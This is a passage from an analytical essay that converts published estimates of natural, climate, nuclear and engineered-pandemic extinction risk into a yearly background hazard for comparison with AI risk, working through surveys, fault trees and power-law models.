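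The frequency of very large volcanic eruptions is less settled. A 2004 estimate put eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometers of material at one every 1.1 million years, while a 2018 estimate put them at one every 17,000 years. The newer rate would be well above the one-in-ten limit if every such eruption were fatal to humanity, but at that rate our species has already survived about a dozen. The largest eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it nearly wiped humans out, but archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time. The eruptions that geologists link to mass extinctions are far larger floods of lava that occur once every 20 to 30 million years.

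Natural hazards therefore add very little to λ. Even the loosest upper limit, 1 in 14,000 a year (about 0.007 percent), is a fourteenth of Binder's illustrative 0.1 percent, and the true value is probably much lower.

### Why the limit does not cover human-made risks

The argument works only for hazards that have stayed constant or declined. Our ancestors' survival is not evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons, because they did not have them. Applied to the 81 years since 1945, the same method would rule out only yearly hazards above about 2.8 percent, which would have left less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long. That limit does not help choose between the published values of λ.

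Some hazards are partly natural. Air travel can spread a new disease that would once have died out locally, and a government might mistake an asteroid strike for a nuclear attack. The limit still slightly constrains risk estimates for such hazards. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the risk of extinction from natural disease at 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions have made such disease at least 14 times more dangerous, or 870 times under their strictest limit.

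They think human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, and give the 1962 Cuban missile crisis as an example. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If just one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their loosest upper limit on natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it, as the nuclear calculation below shows.

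### Climate change

Few researchers have published a probability of extinction from climate change. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 over a century is for existential catastrophe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite the economist Martin Weitzman's rough 2009 estimate of a 1 percent chance of 20°C of warming, which would make most of the planet too hot for people to live in. This estimate is for warming rather than extinction, and it predates the narrower range for climate sensitivity that Ord reported in 2024. Even at the top of that range, 4°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, 20°C of warming would take five doublings, a 32-fold increase. The upper end of a 0.1 to 1 percent range therefore seems high.

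Most analysts consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change low because extinction is so hard to cause. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people inhabit, despite their ability to learn about the threat and respond. Warming takes decades, which leaves time to move, change crops and cut emissions. The risk matters even less for a delay of a few years, because most of the danger would come late in the century or after it. Climate change might also make wars more likely, but an estimate of λ should count those deaths under war.

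### How often nuclear war might happen

The nuclear part of λ is the product of three factors: the yearly chance that one state uses nuclear weapons against another, the chance that the war then grows into a large-scale exchange, and the chance that such an exchange causes extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) likewise treats the steps from conventional to nuclear war and from limited to all-out nuclear war as separate problems, though many published estimates combine them.

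The historical record constrains the first factor only loosely. It makes a yearly chance of 10 percent very unlikely but barely distinguishes between values of 3 percent and below. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, which makes 66 years without nuclear war by 2021. At a yearly chance of 10 percent, a run that long would have a probability of about 0.1 percent. At 3 percent a year the probability would be 13 percent, at 1 percent a year 52 percent, and at 0.1 percent a year 94 percent.

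Analysts also try to learn from near misses. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, set out 14 routes to nuclear war and compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. They declined to calculate a probability because experts disagree about how close the incidents came. Some experts think many came very close, while others think none since 1945 did. Historians can also disagree about a single incident. During the Cuban crisis, American destroyers forced a Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts the captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo and a fellow officer stopped him, while in others the submarine never came near to firing. Hellman thinks 25 percent would be a reasonable estimate of the chance of firing if the first version is right.

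#### Hellman's accident chain

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, published an early quantitative analysis of nuclear deterrence in 2008. The course handout *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Stanford University) explains it step by step. Hellman considered only crises over Cuba to keep the problem manageable.

1. Three events in 50 years could have set off such a crisis: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat of a new blockade of Cuba in the 1980s, and the American plan for missile defenses in eastern Europe. That is 6 percent a year.
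2. One of the three led to a real crisis, so the chance of a crisis is a third of 6 percent, or 2 percent a year.
3. Hellman gave a crisis a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, which makes 0.2 to 1 percent a year.
4. He gave that first use a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to full-scale war, which makes 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year.

Hellman calls the result a lower bound, because war could start in other ways. But the third step is a judgement about a single crisis. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the odds of war at about 1 percent. Hellman discounted this estimate because Bundy did not know about the torpedoes or about the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons already in Cuba. With Bundy's figure, the bottom of the range would fall to 0.002 percent.

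Hellman's later chapter estimates the risk of a major nuclear war at around 1 percent a year, with a range of a third of a percent to 3 percent. The survival record makes 10 percent too high. Hellman argues that 0.1 percent is too low because, at a rate of one major crisis in 66 years, about 15 would occur in a thousand years, and at least one would probably end in nuclear war. This assumes that each crisis has a chance of roughly 7 percent or more of ending that way. If the true chance is Bundy's 1 percent, the yearly risk is about 0.015 percent. Kennedy's odds would make it 0.5 to 0.8 percent, still slightly below Hellman's central estimate unless lesser crises add to the risk. The chapter also uses "nuclear war" and "full-scale nuclear war" interchangeably, so it doesn't account for a nuclear war that stays limited.

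*Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman 2022) compared the nuclear risk before Russia invaded Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk after the invasion to playing once a year for as long as the war lasted. With a six-chambered revolver, that is a rise from about 1 percent a year to 17 percent. No nuclear weapons were used in the first three years of the war, but even with a risk of 17 percent a year, the chance of three years without nuclear use is 58 percent.

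#### A fault tree for false alarms

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models a war in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches missiles in response. It uses a fault tree, which breaks an accident down into the combinations of failures that could cause it. The model does not cover deliberate attacks.

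In the American system, officers meet to examine a warning from one sensor. If a second type of sensor appears to confirm it, a higher-level conference follows, and if the threat still looks real, the president must decide whether to launch. American records from 1977 to 1983 show between 43 and 255 first-level alarms a year. None reached the second level in four of those years, and two did in each of the other three. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the Russian system works much the same way, that the most likely annual chance of a major crisis is 2 percent, and that a crisis makes leaders readier to believe an alarm. They ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges.

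The median estimate of the yearly chance of inadvertent nuclear war was 0.9 percent, with a mean of 2 percent and a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 7 percent. Assuming that leaders would never launch outside a crisis lowered the median to 0.3 percent and the mean to 1 percent.

These figures depend heavily on how the model treats failures that have never happened. Barrett and colleagues first assume that the chance of leaders launching on a false alarm is equally likely to be any value between zero and one, then update on the number of occasions when nobody launched. After n safe occasions, this method gives an average chance of 1 in n + 2, so ten safe occasions would still leave a chance of 1 in 12. The estimates stay high because so few serious alarms are on record. For the same reason, a lower rate of alarms reduces the calculated risk less than one would expect, since it leaves fewer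 safe occasions to learn from. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some inputs are probably too high, but add that the model omits many ways for the system to fail. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges than to particular values.

#### The specialist panel

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts on this question. The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network recruited 41 superforecasters and 110 experts with at least five years' experience in nuclear policy, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. To get a variety of opinions, they asked specialists to nominate people who would agree with them and people who would not. Participants answered two surveys between March and August 2024 and spent a median of nine hours on them. The main question was whether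 nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045, a hundred years after Hiroshima.

The median expert gave a 5 percent chance and the median superforecaster 1 percent. Spread evenly over the 21 years, these are about 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year. The middle half of the experts ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent, and the middle half of the superforecasters from 0.15 to 2.3 percent. The median among 401 members of the public was 10 percent.

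Participants also said how their forecasts would change if particular events happened by 2030. Fighting between Russia and the United States that killed 500 people, which the median expert gave a 5 percent chance, would roughly triple the risk. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which the median expert gave a 25 percent chance, would roughly double it. A deliberate nuclear detonation, other than a test, would multiply the median expert's forecast by 4 and the median superforecaster's by 6.7. The experts' forecasts suggest a chance of very roughly 20 percent that a deliberate first use would be followed by 10 million deaths, and the superforecasters' suggest very roughly 7 percent. Both are near the lower end of Hellman's 10 to 50 percent for escalation, even though 10 million deaths is a much lower threshold than full-scale war.

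The median expert thought that six policy measures, including a secure crisis hotline among all nuclear-armed states, would together halve the risk, but gave the hotline only a 15 percent chance of being set up.

The panel's numbers should be treated with caution. Few participants came from East Asia, eastern Europe or the Middle East, and a third of all participants gave at least one forecast so inconsistent that the researchers had to discard it. The superforecasters' 1 percent is also hard to reconcile with the XPT, where two years earlier the superforecasters' median was 1.83 percent for a nuclear catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. That catastrophe would kill some 80 times as many people as the one the panel forecast, so it should be less likely. The groups had different members and the dates differ by five years, but the discrepancy suggests that forecasts around 1 percent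 could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) announced an October seminar on an article that is based on the panel and gives the same medians. The article draws on the 2024 answers, so it does not reflect the renewed hostility between India and Pakistan that the announcement mentions. Metaculus users gave a newer figure in 2025, an 11 percent chance of thermonuclear war before 2070, according to Shulman and Thornley. The question requires at least two countries to detonate 50 sizeable weapons each outside their own territory, or three countries to detonate ten each. Shulman and Thornley also cite a 2019 estimate by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, who combined several expert and superforecaster figures.

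| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 analysis | Full-scale war arising from a crisis over Cuba | 0.02–0.5% |
| Hellman, later chapter | Major nuclear war | About 1% |
| Barrett and colleagues | Launch by the United States or Russia after a false alarm | 0.9% median, 2% mean |
| Rodriguez | War between the United States and Russia | 0.38% |
| Metaculus users, 2025 | Thermonuclear war before 2070 | About 0.26% |
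| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | About 0.24% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | About 0.05% |

Both estimates near 1 percent come from models of how accidents and crises unfold, while most surveys and forecasts give figures between 0.05 and 0.4 percent. Modelers may see dangers that forecasters overlook, or the models may exaggerate the chance of failures that have never occurred.

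### From nuclear war to extinction

Nuclear war would threaten everyone mainly through nuclear winter, since blast and radiation would kill mainly in and around the countries at war. Soot from burning cities could take years to clear, and the drop in temperature and rainfall could kill most crops. Rodriguez estimates that famine after a war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people on average across possible outcomes. Climate and crop modeling by Xia and colleagues in 2022 also supports a death toll of at least 5 billion. Shulman expects fewer warheads, a lower chance of severe winter and more successful emergency measures, but still expects billions of deaths.

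Other scientists, including Reisner and colleagues in 2018, doubt that the atmospheric effects would be so severe. The US Congress asked for an independent assessment in 2021, and a National Academies committee delivered it in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee traced the effects from the weapons to what would burn, how the fires would behave, how high the smoke would rise, how long it would stay aloft, and what that would do to the climate, ecosystems and society. It found major uncertainties and missing data at every stage. If each of five stages were uncertain by a factor of two, the final result could be wrong by a factor of 32. The committee recommended that researchers run their models on the same cases to find out why the results differ. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, it also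 urged them to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) still describes scientists as divided.

An estimate of λ depends on those extreme cases. A famine that killed 5.5 billion people would leave more than 2 billion alive, so extinction would require something much worse than the average in Rodriguez's estimate. Lasting ruin could also follow if the survivors never rebuilt, but the climate models do not cover recovery.

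Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, denies that nuclear war is an existential risk and says that people who call it one do so "carelessly". Ord's figure for a full-scale war, described earlier, is 2 percent. The XPT superforecasters' medians, as reported by Hadshar, imply about a 2 percent chance of extinction given a nuclear catastrophe, and the specialists' medians imply about 7 percent. These ratios of medians are only a rough guide, and none of the numbers comes from a model that follows the survivors of a nuclear war until they recover or die out.

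### Multiplying the factors

The next table combines a low and a high value for each factor. The first two rows use Hellman's 2008 ranges, because their product, 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, includes all the survey and forecast figures above. For the third factor, the low value is the one in a thousand that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use as an illustration, and the high value is what the XPT specialists' forecasts imply.

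| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a state uses nuclear weapons against another | 0.2% | 1% | 5 |
| Chance that the war becomes a large-scale exchange | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Chance that the exchange causes extinction or unrecovered collapse | 0.1% | 7% | 70 |
| Yearly existential hazard from nuclear war | 0.00002% | 0.035% | 1,750 |

The results range from about 1 in 5 million a year to about 1 in 2,900. The third factor, the chance that a large exchange ends in extinction or permanent collapse, contributes more to this range than the other two together. Raising it from its low value to its high value multiplies the hazard by 70, while doing the same for both the chance of war and the chance of escalation multiplies it by 25. Replacing Hellman's 0.5 percent with the 1 percent from his later chapter would double the high result. Anyone who agrees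 with Scouras would put the third factor, and therefore the result, at or near zero.

The two extremes are less plausible than the values between them because each requires every factor to be at the same end of its range. But the factors may not be independent, since larger arsenals could raise both the second and the third. Ord's figures fall between the extremes, at about 0.001 percent a year, which is ten times his figure for all natural hazards combined but a hundredth of the 0.1 percent in Binder's example. Even the high result is about a third of Binder's figure, so an analyst who uses 0.1 percent a year for λ has to attribute most of it to causes other than nuclear war, natural disasters and climate change.

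## Estimates for engineered pandemics

Engineered pandemics might account for much of the risk from causes other than AI, or very little of it. Ord puts the risk at 1 in 30 over the next century, more than 300 times the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.01 percent for extinction by 2100. The tournament's biorisk specialists fall in between, at 1 percent. Ord's figure also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but that explains the gap with the superforecasters only if such a collapse is hundreds of times as likely as extinction.

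The superforecasters and experts disagreed much less about how an outbreak might start. Williams notes that they gave fairly similar forecasts for laboratory escapes and biological weapons attacks. Some forecasters may never have checked their totals against their forecasts for each route. Or the experts may have been thinking of a route the tournament did not ask about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. In that case, part of their 1 percent is AI risk and does not belong in λ.

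### Three routes to an extinction estimate

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimate the risk in three ways, because there are no past disasters of this kind to count. They present the results as rough order-of-magnitude guesses.

The first estimate comes from the 2008 conference survey, in which the median respondent gave a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over the 92 years, that is about 0.02 percent a year. Respondents estimated the risk of extinction directly, whereas the other two methods need further assumptions to reach it. The survey's weakness is that its respondents already worried about catastrophic risk, and nobody had tested how well they judged small probabilities.

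The second estimate covers research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. A 2015 risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance each year that an accident in such research in the United States would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this, because the assessment judged deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents. They then multiply by four, assuming that the United States does a quarter of the world's research of this type. That gives a 0.016 to 0.8 percent chance each year that research somewhere starts a pandemic. They assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause an existential catastrophe, so the yearly risk of such a catastrophe is between 1 in 62 million and 1 in 1.25 million.

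The weakest step is the assumption that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call this figure "somewhat arbitrary" and intend it to be very conservative. The Gryphon assessment is little help in choosing a better number, since the deadliest outbreak it modeled killed 80 million people, about 1 percent of humanity. Assuming 1 in 100 instead would make the estimated risk 100 times higher with the same laboratory data.

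The third estimate extrapolates from past attacks and wars, using a power law. This is a rule under which the share of events that kill at least x people is

x^(−α)

where α is a constant that researchers fit to the record. For terrorism with chemical or biological weapons, earlier research put α at about 0.5, so each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about three times rarer. The share of attacks that would kill more than 5 billion people is then

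(5,000,000,000)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014

or about one in 70,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year and suppose that a tenth of the attacks on this scale would lead to extinction, for instance because society breaks down. The risk from terrorism comes to about 1 in 700,000 a year.

For wars, α is 0.41, so about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. A new war starts roughly every two years. If biological weapons caused the deaths in a tenth of these extreme wars, and a tenth of those led to extinction, the risk would be 1 in 2 million a year.

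| Basis of the estimate | Yearly risk | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 1 in 4,600 | 2% (by 2100) |
| Accidents and misuse in pathogen research | 1 in 62 million to 1 in 1.25 million | 0.00016–0.008% |
| Power law for terrorism | 1 in 700,000 | 0.014% |
| Power law for war | 1 in 2 million | 0.005% |

The power law's greatest weakness is that it extrapolates from attacks that killed a handful of people to one that kills most of humanity. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. If each had killed at least one person and deaths had followed the power law, about ten of the attacks would have killed ten or more people each, but all 33 together killed nine. The fitted constant may describe injuries as well as deaths. Millett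 and Snyder-Beattie's example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose nerve-gas attacks, by Ord's count, killed 22 people and injured thousands. The result is also very sensitive to α, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut the terrorism estimate by a factor of nine.

The figures that do not rely on the survey add up to about 0.0003 percent a year, even with the research estimate at its highest. That is very small compared with λ in Binder's example, which is 0.1 percent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think the true risk could be much higher, because methods based on the past leave out technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons, which they regard as the main source of future danger.

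Millett and Snyder-Beattie could accept such a wide spread of estimates because their question was whether to spend money on prevention. If future generations count, prevention is at least 100 times more cost-effective than ordinary biosecurity spending, even in their most expensive case. A model of delaying AI needs a more precise figure. Leigh's lecture uses Ord's risk estimate of around 3 percent a century, but takes the economic argument for prevention from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, whose own estimates, except the one based on a survey, are more than a hundred times lower than Ord's.

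### The case against large estimates

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad examines Ord's chapter on pandemics and finds no argument that would support the estimate of 1 in 30. Ord lists dangerous pathogens that escaped from laboratories. Thorstad accepts that laboratories leak, but asks why a leak would end civilization. Ord also describes the scale of the Soviet weapons program, which employed 9,000 scientists, but omits how far it fell short of its goals. Thorstad quotes a specialist who concluded that the program never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of even a single battle.

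It is also unclear who would have a motive to develop a pathogen that threatens all of humanity. Ord suggests in one sentence that states might do so as a deterrent. Thorstad answers that nuclear weapons already serve that purpose and are easier to aim. According to Williams, many XPT forecasters had the same doubt, though some thought such a weapon might appeal to a state without nuclear arms. Ord cites Aum Shinrikyo as a group that wanted to destroy humanity, as do Millett and Snyder-Beattie, but Thorstad says the research on the cult shows that it did not. If he is right, one of the main examples of a capable group with that aim is wrong.

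Even someone with the means and the motive would find it much harder to kill everyone than to kill a great many people. To bring the world's population below 5,000, the XPT's threshold for extinction, a disease would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million. A disease that killed 99.9 percent of people would leave 8 million alive. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that the disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and get past every medical defense. Disease is known to have wiped out several amphibian species but only one mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island. The essay *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* accepts that biotechnology could cause a global catastrophe but doubts that it poses a significant extinction risk.

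This argument is weaker against Ord's figure than against a forecast of extinction, because Ord would also count a plague whose survivors never rebuilt. His estimate then depends on the chance of recovery. A pandemic would leave farmland, machines and libraries intact, so recovery might be easier than after a nuclear war that killed as many people. Ord's reading of the Black Death also supports recovery, since regions that lost a quarter to a half of their people faltered and then recovered. Ord gives a full-scale nuclear war, which might kill about 5 billion people, a 2 percent chance of ending human potential. The one-in-ten chance of extinction that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume after 5 billion deaths looks high by comparison.

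### Replies to the criticism

A reader of Thorstad's essay objected that the safety record of amateur biology today is poor evidence about amateur biology in 2085, because nobody could have data on the later period yet, however dangerous it turns out to be. Ord notes that the cost of sequencing a genome fell by a factor of 10,000 between 2007 and the writing of *The Precipice*. According to the Australian Treasury's lecture, terrorists kept trying to use biological agents for decades, so a lack of ability seems to have held them back, and that barrier may be weakening.

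Another reader agreed that the risk would probably rise, but pointed out that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, and still found Ord's 3 percent "ad hoc and opaque". New technology is a good reason not to treat the historical estimates as a ceiling, but it does not by itself justify 1 in 30. Someone could reach that figure by assuming, for example, a one-in-three chance that the technology becomes widely available this century and a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe if it does. People can reasonably disagree about both numbers, and the laboratory and terrorism records do little to constrain either.

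Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that uncertainty should raise a very low risk estimate. Suppose an analyst is 99 percent sure that the yearly risk is one in a million but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is one in 10,000. The average is about two in a million, double the figure the analyst thinks most likely, because the unlikely higher figure adds about as much to the average as the likely one.

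Secrecy also limits the published arguments. Researchers who know of a plausible way to cause a catastrophe have good reason not to describe it, and the XPT's organizers did not let participants debate extinction from pathogens for the same reason. Thorstad reports that he has struggled to get people who give high estimates to tell him what the threat is. Outsiders cannot tell whether someone who withholds their reasoning has a strong argument, a weak one, or none. Specialists' forecasts partly avoid this problem, because specialists can give a probability without giving their reasons. The XPT's biorisk specialists gave about a third of Ord's figure, but only seven of them answered the final survey.

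An attacker might also partly overcome the difficulty of killing everyone with one disease by releasing several. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think the worst attacks could involve more than one pathogen. They point to Native American peoples who had no immunity to European diseases and sometimes faced several at once. One of these peoples, the Western Abenaki, lost 98 percent of its population. But even three diseases that each killed 90 percent of people, independently of one another, would leave one person in 1,000, or about 8 million worldwide. The real number of survivors would probably be higher, because people isolated enough to escape one disease would tend to escape the others. Multiple releases therefore strengthen the case for collapse more than the case for extinction.

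### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* (*Confronting risks of mirror life*) of a danger that hardly anyone had discussed when Ord made his estimates. Mirror bacteria would be artificial microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody has made one. The scientists, some of whom had worked toward the technology, warned that the immune defenses of people, animals and plants might not recognize mirror bacteria, and that natural predators might not keep them in check. They thought the ability to create these bacteria was probably at least a decade away, and recommended against trying to create them.

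The warning gave no probability, but it is relevant to the argument about survivors. A disease that passes from person to person may never reach an isolated community, but an organism that could live in the environment and infect many species would not need human contact to spread, and it might also destroy food supplies. If the scientists are right about the biology, living in a remote place or having a rare resistance to infection would offer less protection than skeptics suppose.

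How much this should raise λ is unclear. For a delay of two or three years, the effect should be close to zero because the technology would not be ready. Over several decades it could matter, though much of the danger may be gone if laboratories follow the recommendation. An analyst who starts from Ord's table should also avoid counting mirror bacteria twice. They could fall under engineered pandemics, but in 2020 they would also have fit under unforeseen human-made risks, to which Ord gave a separate 1 in 30.

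### Recent surveys of human-caused epidemics

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked about a much smaller disaster than extinction or collapse. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert gave 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI models had gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

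The 0.3 percent baseline is the appropriate figure for a non-AI hazard. It is not strictly free of AI, because the experts were forecasting 2028 as they expected it to be, but most thought the AI abilities in question would arrive between 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that one arrived far sooner, with OpenAI's o3 model matching the virologists by April 2025. A delay analysis should count the increase above 0.3 percent separately, as a risk from AI systems already in use. Safeguards might remove most of that increase. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent, but at 0.4 percent if companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders and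 customers.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a similar question about how likely an outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, was to kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3 percent. The middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200, so respondents disagreed widely even though the two surveys' medians matched.

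The forecasters then learned the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted basic laboratory work, some with the help of language models. Of those with the models, 5.2 percent completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. The forecasters had expected 27 and 12 percent. Their median estimate for a large outbreak then fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Part of the original estimate therefore probably reflected the help they expected AI to give, though the novices without it had also done worse than expected. The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones are much more capable, so it is weak evidence about the danger from AI now.

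An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is about 80,000 times smaller than extinction, so neither survey measures the background hazard, but both help show where the estimates disagree. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power law, with one attack a year, implies a 0.3 percent yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 100,000 people, the same as the experts' baseline. Ord's 1 in 30 averages about 0.034 percent a year. If that risk were spread evenly over the century and human-caused epidemics of this size stayed as rare as the experts expect for 2028, about one in nine of them would have to be an existential catastrophe. On the superforecasters' figure, about one in 2,300 would cause extinction. One in nine is hard to believe for outbreaks that people could cause today. Ord's estimate makes more sense if most of the danger comes later in the century, from technology that does not exist yet.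 In that case, the yearly risk during a short delay that starts now would be much less than 0.034 percent.

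## Turning catastrophe and per-century figures into a yearly existential hazard

Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics works out at about 0.034 percent a year, and the same calculation converts any other long-run figure. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is the same every year, and call it q. Humanity survives one year with probability 1 − q and T years with probability (1 − q)^T. If the risk over the whole period is P, then (1 − q)^T equals 1 − P, which gives

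q = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

With the continuous hazard rate λ of Binder's model, the survival chance is e^(−λT), which gives

λ = −ln(1 − P) / T

At low rates the two results are almost the same. A λ of 0.1 percent corresponds to a q of 0.09995 percent. Hazard rates are more convenient because, unlike probabilities, they can be added over time and across independent causes. In an example from Gan, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, but the probability of catastrophe in that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

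Dividing P by T is quicker than either formula. The table shows how much accuracy it costs over a century.

| Risk over 100 years | P / T | −ln(1 − P) / T | Simple division is too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 30 | 0.0333% | 0.0339% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 6 | 0.167% | 0.182% | 9% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.500% | 0.693% | 28% |

The shortfall is roughly half of P. It is trivial compared with Ord's factor-of-3 margin when P is 1 in 30, but it starts to matter when P is 1 in 2, because in many futures humanity is gone well before the century ends. The risk is then spread over fewer than 100 years on average, so the risk in each year must be higher.

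### Removing AI from a total

Dividing the total chance of survival by the chance of surviving AI removes the AI risk from other totals, as it did from Ord's earlier. Subtracting the AI risk instead gives nearly the same answer when both risks are small, but not when they are large. If the total risk is 60 percent and the AI risk is 50 percent, subtraction leaves 10 percent for everything else. Division gives a survival chance of 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent, which is a risk of 20 percent.

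Division is right if the 50 percent is the chance that AI would destroy humanity provided nothing else did so first, which is how Shulman and Thornley read the entries in Ord's table. A forecaster might instead mean the chance that AI will be what destroys humanity. If all the hazards are constant, AI then accounts for 50/60 of the total hazard, and the remaining sixth gives a non-AI risk of about 14 percent. The XPT question was whether AI would cause extinction, which fits this second meaning better. For the superforecasters, all three methods give the same non-AI risk of 0.62 percent.

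The next table converts the main estimates into yearly hazards. The XPT figures cover the 78 years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100.

| Estimate | Risk without AI (P) | −ln(1 − P) | Years (T) | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, natural risks only | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.0001% |
| Ord, all non-AI entries combined | 8.7% | 0.091 | 100 | 0.091% |
| Ord, total with AI removed | 1 − (5/6)/(9/10) = 7.4% | 0.077 | 100 | 0.077% |
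| 2008 conference survey, total with AI removed | 1 − 0.81/0.95 = 14.7% | 0.159 | 92 | 0.17% |
| 2008 conference survey, other named causes combined | 11.1% | 0.118 | 92 | 0.13% |
| XPT superforecasters, total with AI removed | 1 − 0.99/0.9962 = 0.62% | 0.0062 | 78 | 0.0080% |
| XPT superforecasters, other named causes combined | 0.09% | 0.0009 | 78 | 0.0012% |
| XPT experts, total with AI removed | 1 − 0.94/0.97 = 3.1% | 0.031 | 78 | 0.040% |
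| XPT specialists, other named causes combined | 1.6% | 0.016 | 78 | 0.020% |
| All XPT participants, total with AI removed | 1 − 0.978/0.99 = 1.2% | 0.012 | 78 | 0.016% |

Ord's rows cover every kind of existential catastrophe, while the survey and tournament rows cover only extinction. Excluding the row for natural risks, the highest hazard is about 150 times the lowest. Ord's two results are close to the 0.1 percent in Binder's example. The superforecasters' results are lower by a factor of roughly 10 when calculated from their total, and roughly 90 when calculated from the causes they were asked about.

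The 0.040 percent for XPT experts needs the most caution, because its two inputs come from different groups. The 6 percent total that the Forecasting Research Institute reports is the median for experts in every field, whereas the 3 percent for AI is the median of 29 AI specialists. Specialists and other experts can disagree a good deal about the same hazard. For extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100, the institute reports medians of 0.55 percent for nuclear specialists, 0.7 percent for people who study existential risk in general, and 0.19 percent for experts outside the nuclear field. The hazard without AI would rise to 0.066 percent a year if the median AI figure among all the experts were 1 percent, and would fall to 0.014 percent if it were 5 percent.

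In the 80,000 Hours interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Karger at one point mistakenly recalls the AI extinction forecasts as 6 percent for AI experts and 1 percent for superforecasters, which are the totals for all causes. Elsewhere in the interview Karger gives 3 percent and 0.38 percent, which match the figures Hadshar published. Anyone who subtracted the mistaken 6 percent from the experts' 6 percent total would conclude that the background hazard is zero.

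The last row of the table avoids most of this problem, since nearly the same people answered both questions. But it blends two groups with very different views, and even within one group, the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the individual differences.

### Different horizons

A larger risk estimate can imply a smaller yearly hazard if it covers a longer period. Leslie's 30 percent over five centuries works out to 0.071 percent a year, while Ord's 17 percent over one century works out to 0.18 percent a year. Both estimates include risk from AI.

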